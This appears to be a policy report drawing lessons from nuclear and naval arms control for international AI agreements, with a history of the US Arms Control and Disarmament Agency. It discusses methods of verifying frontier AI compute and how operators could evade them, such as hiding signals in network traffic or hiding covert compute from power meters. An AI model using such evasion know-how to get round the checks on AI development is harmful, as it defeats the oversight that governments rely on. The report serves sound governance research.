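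buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total over ten years at more than 300 inspections. Visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works on nuclear security, Russia also stopped meeting in the commission that handled disputes, although it promised to respect the limits on weapons. The United States kept sending its own notifications for a few months after the suspension, hoping that Russia would return.

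New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States did not respond (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russian officials then said they would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore high-level military talks suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). By December, they were still not negotiating a replacement. Each government can still watch the other by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

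### Why thorough inspections are hard to accept

An inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table earlier show how it can prevent a deal. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, and racing alone 4. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to race as well, so that both end up with 2. Cheating on a rival that holds back is then worth

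4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*

which is less than 3 if *d* is above one half. Now suppose that inspections also cost each side *s* in exposed secrets, whether or not it cheats. Restraint under inspection is worth 3 − *s*, and an open race is worth 2, so both sides will accept inspections only if *s* is below 1. If the visits needed to catch half of all cheating would cost either side more than that, there is no deal, even though both would prefer restraint.

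In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Khrushchev offered no more than three and regarded inspectors as spies. He also had a weakness to hide, since his boasts about missiles were a bluff. In 1963 the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and underground testing continued.

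Better inspection methods can reduce *s* without reducing *d*. The covers on New START warheads hid their design but not their number. At one Soviet factory, American inspectors X-rayed sealed canisters to distinguish a permitted missile from a similar-looking banned one. In both cases, negotiators picked the single fact the other side needed and found a way to show little else.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

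The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It set up no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged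 the programme in 1992.

Without inspections, the Soviet side could not verify American compliance either. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed this was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. Earlier visits might have removed one excuse for the Soviet programme, although they would not necessarily have ended it.

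It is less clear that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. American and British experts who visited Biopreparat in January 1991 left convinced that it had worked on weapons, despite their hosts' evasions, but Pasechnik had already told them what to look for. The equipment that grows bacteria for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it said the system would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and trade secrets. In the terms used above, American officials thought *d* was too low and *s* too high.

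### What inspectors could see of frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, looks more like biology than missiles, because the same equipment has civilian and military uses and private companies own most of the secrets. A trained model is also a file that anyone with access can copy.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to observe. Large data centres are visible from space and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists both signs, along with unusual power consumption, among those a government could monitor without the other side's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them, because many small data centres could together train one large model.

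It is much easier to hide what the chips are computing. From outside, a data centre training a banned model may look like one serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking that the declared work is what the operator claims, and checking that there is no undeclared work in known or secret data centres. The second task gets harder as algorithms improve, because a cheat can do more with fewer chips.

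To rely on test results, an inspector has to know that the model tested is the one the developer is actually using, and that the test measures what it is supposed to. If the test is poor, even an authentic result would reassure a rival without good reason. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could eventually confirm that the right model was tested, but they warn that the science of testing is still young.

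The table summarises the main methods, using mostly the assessments of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Where large data centres are | Reveals little about what the chips compute | Usable now |
| Inspectors in data centres | How many chips there are and whether they stay there | The host has to let rivals in | Usable now |
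| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost any violation | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Usable now |
| Taps on network cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | An operator may hide signals in the traffic | Needs research and construction |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Weak on their own | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | A state may be able to defeat them | Exist in basic form, but need research for this use |

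Current verification methods offer a poor trade-off between certainty and secrecy. A whistleblower exposes few secrets but may never come forward, while inspectors in a data centre might see much that its owner wants to keep private. Researchers hope that technical methods will provide more certainty and expose less.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap for this purpose. A device on every cable into a data centre would compute a fingerprint of the data passing through, from which nobody could practically recover the data. The inspector would keep the fingerprints while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspector could pick records at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data and report only the result. An optical splitter would let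 the operator see everything that reached the inspector.

The arithmetic is the same as for missile inspections. If one record in a thousand were false, an inspector who checked 3,200 records at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the tap would detect hidden work only if the results left through the tapped cables. Someone would still have to make sure that there were no other cables and that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

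Other technical methods also have gaps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity from an inspector who had only a power meter. Some chips already have sealed areas that can prove which program they are running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these as needing more research before governments could rely on them. As a fallback, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

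Harack and colleagues assessed what governments could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious work. They judged that pooling resources for a joint project is already verifiable. Rules on computing in data centres are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after the five years, while limits on AI weapons would still be difficult to verify. These are expert judgments about systems that mostly do not exist. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, but expect determined cheats to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The five years begin only when governments start serious work, and AI may change a great deal in the meantime.

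### Are small steps enough?

Some analysts want rivals to begin with confidence-building measures and leave verified limits until later. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules are close to impossible for now because the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry and China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' models. Governments might change their minds after a serious AI accident, so the paper recommends that they build private diplomatic channels and expert networks beforehand. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly suggests that the two countries share some AI research and agree on how to define urgent safety concerns.

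The nuclear record gives this view some support. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement came years before the INF inspections, and the link between the risk reduction centres outlasted inspections under New START. But this order of events does not show that small agreements led to large ones, because the small ones may simply have been easier to reach.

Critics reply that small steps can replace larger ones. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this "useful but woefully insufficient", because the five main nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. That month the American and Chinese leaders also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions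 involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Each would probably struggle to check the other's compliance.

The critics are right if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve. Gottemoeller and Zhukov make a similar point about the risk reduction centres, which were no use against Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine because they were not designed to deal with deliberate threats. If the rivals are instead in an assurance game, small steps might be enough, and waiting for perfect verification could waste an opportunity.

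A government that is unsure which game it is in could take the small steps and pay for verification research at the same time. Some of that research could build confidence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, already explores what the two countries might verify together. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and having experts try to defeat proposed systems. Before either country promises any limits, the United States and China could try to cheat each other's network taps in a test data centre, using an old model that no longer contains any secrets.

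## How can rivals begin and sustain restraint?

Hotlines and inspections give rivals information, but somebody still has to hold back. A government can negotiate limits, promise restraint if enough others join, or hold back first and invite its rival to follow. States have tried all three with weapons, and AI companies have recently made their own pledges.

### Restraint without a treaty

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that rivals can limit an arms race without signing anything. One state stops doing something, makes sure its rival notices, and continues to hold back only if the rival does the same. Neither needs to trust the other, because each expects that if it resumes, the other will immediately do so too. Schelling thought the United States and the Soviet Union already had several such arrangements. For example,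 their patrolling bombers stayed behind recognisable lines, and neither jammed the other's military communications.

Schelling thought that unspoken limits have to be simple. Two states might each stop all nuclear tests, but if each chose its own exceptions for size and altitude, they would be unlikely to choose the same ones. The rival must also understand what the restraint is for. If the United States moved its missiles to submarines so that they could survive a surprise attack and would not have to be fired in a hurry, Soviet planners might see only new missiles. An unspoken arrangement lacks the treaty wording that can make up for such a misunderstanding.

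Schelling's main example was a halt in nuclear testing that the American, British and Soviet governments had kept since late 1958 without a signed agreement. It broke down about a year after the essay appeared, in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the work had probably begun during the halt. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

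The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more deliberate method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government would announce a series of small concessions in advance, explain that they were meant to reduce tension, and carry them out on schedule even if its rival did not respond at once. Each concession would be easy to check and too small to endanger the country. If the rival reciprocated, later concessions could be larger; if it took advantage, the government would resist and then return to the plan.

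A series of concessions can persuade a rival when a single one would not. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is sincere. A sincere rival would carry out each promised concession 90 percent of the time, and a deceitful one 60 percent of the time, since small concessions are easy to fake. The government should raise its estimate of the chance of sincerity to 50 percent after one kept promise, 60 percent after two and 69 percent after three. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint was the better choice once confidence passed 50 percent. A concession requiring a greater sacrifice works faster. If a deceitful rival would make it only 30 percent of the time, that one step would raise the estimate from 40 to 67 percent.

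President Kennedy tried something close to Osgood's method on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. The two governments signed the hotline agreement ten days after the speech and the partial test ban in August. But the United States gave up little by halting tests, since neither country had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere that year, and they had already agreed to hold talks on a ban. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, and might have led to a treaty without the speech.

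### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest reciprocal cuts came in 1991. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin made further promises for Russia in January 1992.

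The American promises covered about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads on land, and the navy removed several hundred more weapons from its ships and submarines. The United States finished the withdrawals by July 1992. By comparison, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

The Soviet side of the exchange is much less certain. Its short-range warheads had been moved to Russia from the other Soviet republics by May 1992, and Russia later said it had cut the arsenal by three-quarters. But Western estimates of the original arsenal ranged from 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, so a three-quarters cut could mean anywhere from 9,000 to more than 16,000 warheads. The initiatives included no inspections or exchange of detailed figures, and nobody outside Russia has confirmed how many warheads it destroyed. In 2004 the United States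 said it was concerned that Russia had not fully kept its promises.

Both governments also had reasons to act alone. Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and American short-range missiles in Germany had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The initiatives therefore show that reciprocal steps can be fast when both sides already want the same thing. They are weaker evidence that such steps can persuade a reluctant rival, which the United States had failed to do when it gave up biological weapons.

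### The Washington Naval Treaty

Negotiators can also agree on limits in advance, which lets them settle how much each side may keep. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new fleets. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, including 30 American ones. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. It set these limits, in tons:

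| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The signatories also agreed not to build new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep any new battleship below 35,000 tons. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would give way.

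Competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number a country could have, and navies began building ships up to the permitted size. A conference in 1927 failed because the United States and Britain could not agree on cruiser numbers. In 1930 those two countries and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. Italy and Japan also built some cruisers heavier than they declared.

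Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

The limits on battleships lasted nearly 15 years, but the treaty was probably not the only reason. Every signatory had war debts or reluctant taxpayers, and the US Congress might not have paid for the fleet that Hughes offered to scrap. Battleships were also unusually easy to count. An AI agreement could repeat the problem with cruisers, because a limit on the computing power used to train models would encourage developers to improve their algorithms instead.

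### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

When the parties start out very unequal, the stronger ones may have to offer something in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. In exchange, members would share civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

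In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, ended their weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected them.

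The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and disarmament by the nuclear powers, but both promises have problems. Civilian technology can help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. The disarmament promise had no timetable, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect in 1970.

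A similar bargain for AI would be harder to design, because civilian and military AI are often the same system. The leading countries could perhaps offer others access to their models over the internet without handing the models over. But that would leave the others dependent on a supplier that could cut them off, so they might reasonably ask for more.

### Promises that depend on other promises

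When there are many parties, each may be willing to hold back only if most of the others do. A conditional commitment binds a party only if enough others make the same promise.

Suppose there are five countries. Each one that holds back loses 3 points and earns 1 point for every country, itself included.

| Number holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
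| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

Without a deal, each of the five countries does better by 2 if it races, whatever the others do, so all five race and get a payoff of 0. They could instead sign a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. Signing is safe because a single refusal leaves everyone free to race. Each country also gains by signing when the others do, because refusing would leave it with 0 instead of 2.

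Requiring everyone's signature gives each country a veto. If each of five countries has an independent 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that all five will sign is only 59 percent. If four signatures are enough, the chance rises to 92 percent. But then each country would like to be the one that stays out, since it would get a payoff of 4 while the others got 1. A treaty can also require ratification by the countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it.

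Conditional commitments work badly if nobody knows when they apply. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was needed, even though they wanted to cooperate. AI developers face a similar problem because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Mengesha suggests a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies, and might lose a financial bond if they failed to follow them.

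Conditions can also loosen restraint. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, a leading AI company, has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from bearing the burden of safety alone. But if every company had the same rule, one careless competitor could free all the others to lower their safeguards.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer pause some of its work when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It would also notify other developers, who would pause related work until they had adequate precautions. Fudan University in Shanghai has described a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to effective verification. The reasoning is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind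 without doing much for safety.

### Timing and exit clauses

A conditional pledge removes the fear of holding back alone, but a country may still cheat after the pledge takes effect. In the five-country example, a country that cheats secretly gets 4 a year instead of 2 until the others find out, after which everyone races and gets nothing. It gains by cheating if it can stay undetected for more than half of the time the agreement has left. That is more than five years when ten years remain, but only a little over six months when one year remains. An agreement with a fixed end date therefore becomes more fragile as that date approaches, unless the parties expect to renew it.

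Exit clauses involve a similar trade-off. A long notice period gives the other parties time to prepare, but it may leave them bound while a country that cheats gains a lead. A short period lets a country prepare in secret and then leave legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and lets each country judge for itself whether its supreme interests justify leaving. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and argued in 2003 that it had to wait only one more day.

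Louis Sohn, a professor of international law who also wrote for Daedalus, had warned against letting states decide alone whether their withdrawal was justified. He wanted an international tribunal to decide, while allowing a threatened state to take emergency steps in the meantime. Under his plan, a two-thirds vote that included most of the main powers could also change technical rules, so that a new invention would not wreck the whole treaty. A great power would probably ignore a tribunal ruling it disliked. The provision for updating rules seems more useful for AI, where a limit could be out of date within months.

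The best moment for an agreement may come suddenly. Schelling thought that a severe crisis might make both superpowers want limits at once, and recommended having procedures, staff and equipment ready. A government centre could prepare fairly cheaply by keeping draft agreements for several kinds of AI emergency.

### The AI companies' slowdown pledges

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

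On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and the other steps depended on other companies and governments.

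*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. A company gives up little by supporting a joint plan that does not yet have terms. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

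Anthropic took a more concrete step in November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model. No security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

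Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into the next model still happens.

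Waiting periods might do more. The AI Futures Project expects that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, to postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently support its estimates. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

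### What a pledge can signal to a rival state

A company's delay shows that it is willing to lose some time for safety. This could influence a rival government, because fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a leading developer acts as though the danger is real, Chinese officials may be less likely to dismiss American warnings as a trick to slow them down.

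Anthropic's delay reveals much less about the intentions of the United States, because a company cannot bind its government. But foreign officials may not distinguish sharply between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who take this view might see Anthropic's delay as American restraint, but they would also take into account the companies that carried on.

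Anthropic's delay also did not invite a matching step from China. One of its main purposes was to protect the model from theft, including by foreign governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and still wants strict controls on chip exports. Chinese officials also could not easily check the delay from outside.

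Only a large sacrifice will persuade a suspicious rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. If the AI Futures Project is right, the real delay is less than 2 percent of the lead.

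Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while they expect to need many years, far more than the American lead allows. A general pause would be a much clearer signal than a delay at one company, and closer to the simple limits that Schelling favoured. It would also give China a chance to catch up while the United States waited for an answer, so a government would need to decide beforehand what response it expected and by when.

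Patell and Guest study a different kind of restraint, in which the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The promise is meant to stop a frightened rival from attacking first. Such a promise is hard to make credible, because the gains from dominance could outweigh any penalty for breaking it. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough. Sincere leaders might also change their minds or lose office.

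Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could make a country dominant, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be that country, and a 40 percent chance that it would then abuse its power. The overall danger is 10 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the rival would attack only when the danger exceeded 7 percent, reassurance that halved the chance of abuse from 40 to 20 percent would prevent a war by reducing the danger to 5 percent. But if the rival were certain of American dominance, the same reassurance would reduce the danger only from 40 to 20 percent, and the rival would still attack. It is therefore easier to reassure a rival early, while the outcome of the race is uncertain.

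### How strong is the evidence?

The table matches the main obstacles to the mechanisms that seem to suit them best.

| Obstacle | Mechanism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Reciprocated first steps | Moderate: rivals responded in 1963 and 1991, but had other reasons to do so |
| Cheating | Inspections, with a right to respond to a breach | Fairly strong for missiles, but weak for AI, where the methods are mostly untested |
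| Unequal gains | Agreed ratios, or benefits in exchange for restraint | Moderate: the naval ratios lasted nearly 15 years, but Japan's resentment helped to end them |
| Many parties | Conditional commitments | Weak: many treaties start this way, but it is unclear how much restraint the condition adds |

"Best practice" is a strong term for so few cases. Even four successes out of four could be luck, since a mechanism that works only half the time would produce that record once in 16 tries. The nuclear cases are also not independent, since most involve the same two countries. Historians are also more likely to study a famous treaty than an offer that a rival ignored. A minister considering a first step towards China would learn more from the conditions behind each success, such as that both governments already wanted the weapons gone in 1991.

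## What did the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency achieve?

The closest precedent for a government centre on arms races is the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which operated from September 1961 to April 1999. It studied arms control, advised the president and negotiated treaties, usually with a few hundred staff. ACDA contributed to several important treaties, mostly when it had powerful allies elsewhere in government. It also funded some of the most admired game theory of the Cold War, but that research seems to have had no effect on policy.

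### Humphrey's case for a dedicated agency

In the 1950s, no part of the American government had the staff and money to study arms control continuously. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on disarmament, described the results in Daedalus in 1960. President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen as a special assistant for disarmament in 1955. Stassen had direct access to the president, but he was also the chief negotiator and was often abroad. While Stassen was away in 1957, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, persuaded Eisenhower to curtail his authority. Stassen resigned the next year, and the work returned to the State Department. The department had no money for research and had to negotiate almost every decision with four other agencies. Between 1958 and mid-1960, the United States entered four sets of talks in "various degrees of unpreparedness".

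Temporary groups had not helped much. Stassen's eight task forces on inspection never published a report, and Humphrey saw little sign of their work in American policy. In 1959 the State Department asked a Boston lawyer, Charles Coolidge, to review disarmament policy with a temporary staff. The department found his report useless and had to start again a few days before meeting its allies.

The military agencies had the expertise but not the motivation. In April 1959, senior officials asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons, to study how a country could hide a nuclear test, and the Defense Department to study how to detect one. The commission finished its experiments that year, but the Defense Department did not start until 1960 because two of its divisions spent months arguing over who should do the work.

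Humphrey wanted Congress to create a "National Peace Agency" in the Executive Office of the President, with its own budget. It would study methods of inspection, the military effects of possible agreements, and their effects on towns and industries that depended on weapons. It would also coordinate the departments, though the State Department would still negotiate. The departments often undercut one another. The State Department sometimes proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States reduce their forces, and the Pentagon then announced that it was cutting its own anyway. Humphrey thought no organisation could make up for a president who was not interested.

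### What Congress created

President Kennedy signed the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) on 26 September. Congress gave the new agency, ACDA, four main functions: research, negotiation, public information, and running the American part of any future inspection system. The Act lists thirteen areas of research, including detecting weapons tests, estimating other countries' military spending from their budgets and industrial output, and improving communication between governments to prevent accidental war. ACDA could do this research itself or pay outsiders for it.

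ACDA differed from Humphrey's plan mainly in that it could negotiate. Its position in the government was also more complicated, because its director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the Secretary of State but worked under the Secretary's direction. The president could set up a procedure to hear major disputes between the director and other agencies. Kennedy said in *Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill* that the first director, William Foster, would rank as an Under Secretary of State, which is below the cabinet.

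Thomas Graham, who spent much of his career at ACDA, argued to a Senate subcommittee that arms control needs a separate agency rather than a larger office within the State Department (Graham, 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). The department's main job, he said, is to maintain good relations with other countries, but arms control often requires officials to damage those relations, for example by pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty. Inside the department, the bureau responsible for the country concerned would usually prevail over arms control officials.

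Some critics feared that the agency would attract cranks. Krepon's *ACDA* quotes former Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett's warning to Congress that the agency might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Congress required a background investigation of every employee, consultant and contractor. It also barred ACDA from committing the country to any disarmament without a treaty or a further law. Kennedy chose experienced Republicans for the most visible positions, and Lovett joined the agency's advisory committee.

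### A small agency among large ones

During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy complained that fewer than a hundred people in Washington worked on peace. ACDA's first annual report gave its staff as 101, as The Spectator's *The voice of the turtle* (1970) noted. The staff later grew to between 200 and 300, according to *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*. Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, put the agency's annual budget at $61.2 million. The Pentagon was then spending more than $250 billion a year, or roughly $4,000 for every dollar ACDA spent.

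Michael Krepon, who worked at ACDA under President Carter, writes that the agency never felt independent. In his view, it could achieve something only with the State Department's support and the president's guidance. The table sets out the agency's record, mostly from Krepon's and Graham's accounts.

| Period and director | Position in the government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–68, William Foster | The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, supported the agency | Contributions to the 1963 test ban, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
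| 1969–73, Gerard Smith | Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, negotiated secretly behind Smith's back | The first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union, with serious gaps |
| 1973–77, Fred Iklé | The White House cut the budget by 30 percent in 1973 | Iklé rebuilt the agency, but its staff began to divide over arms control |
| 1977–81, Paul Warnke and two successors | Warnke was close to the Secretary of State but had many enemies outside the administration | A second strategic arms treaty, which the Senate never approved |
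| Early 1980s | The agency usually sided with opponents of agreements at the Pentagon | Few agreements |
| 1993–99, John Holum | The White House gave it little support | A comprehensive test ban treaty and the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, followed by abolition |

This largely supports Krepon's view, except that ACDA achieved a good deal under Holum with little support. The early 1980s show that independence from the State Department did not make the agency a reliable advocate of arms control, because the president chose its director.

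When the National Security Council discussed arms control, ACDA's director had a separate seat alongside the Secretary of State. Dean Rust worked at ACDA for more than 25 years. In an interview published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he recalled that directors seldom went to the president against the Secretary of State. But they could if necessary, and Rust thought this sometimes made a difference.

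### Which treaties needed the agency?

A treaty credited to ACDA might have happened without it, so the agency's contribution is clearest where it argued for something the rest of the government opposed.

Graham's strongest example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the early 1960s, the State Department wanted a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while it thought West Germany might get a share of them through the fleet. According to Graham, ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone. It then led the American side in the Geneva negotiations. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. That may be right, but President Johnson had stopped pressing allies to accept the fleet in December 1964, which removed the main obstacle. ACDA probably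 deserves credit for having a treaty ready to negotiate when the president changed his mind.

In 1993, ACDA also argued for extending a halt in American nuclear testing. Every other agency initially opposed the extension, but President Clinton eventually agreed to it. This is good evidence that ACDA could change a decision, although the account comes from Graham, who was the agency's acting director that year and is not a neutral source.

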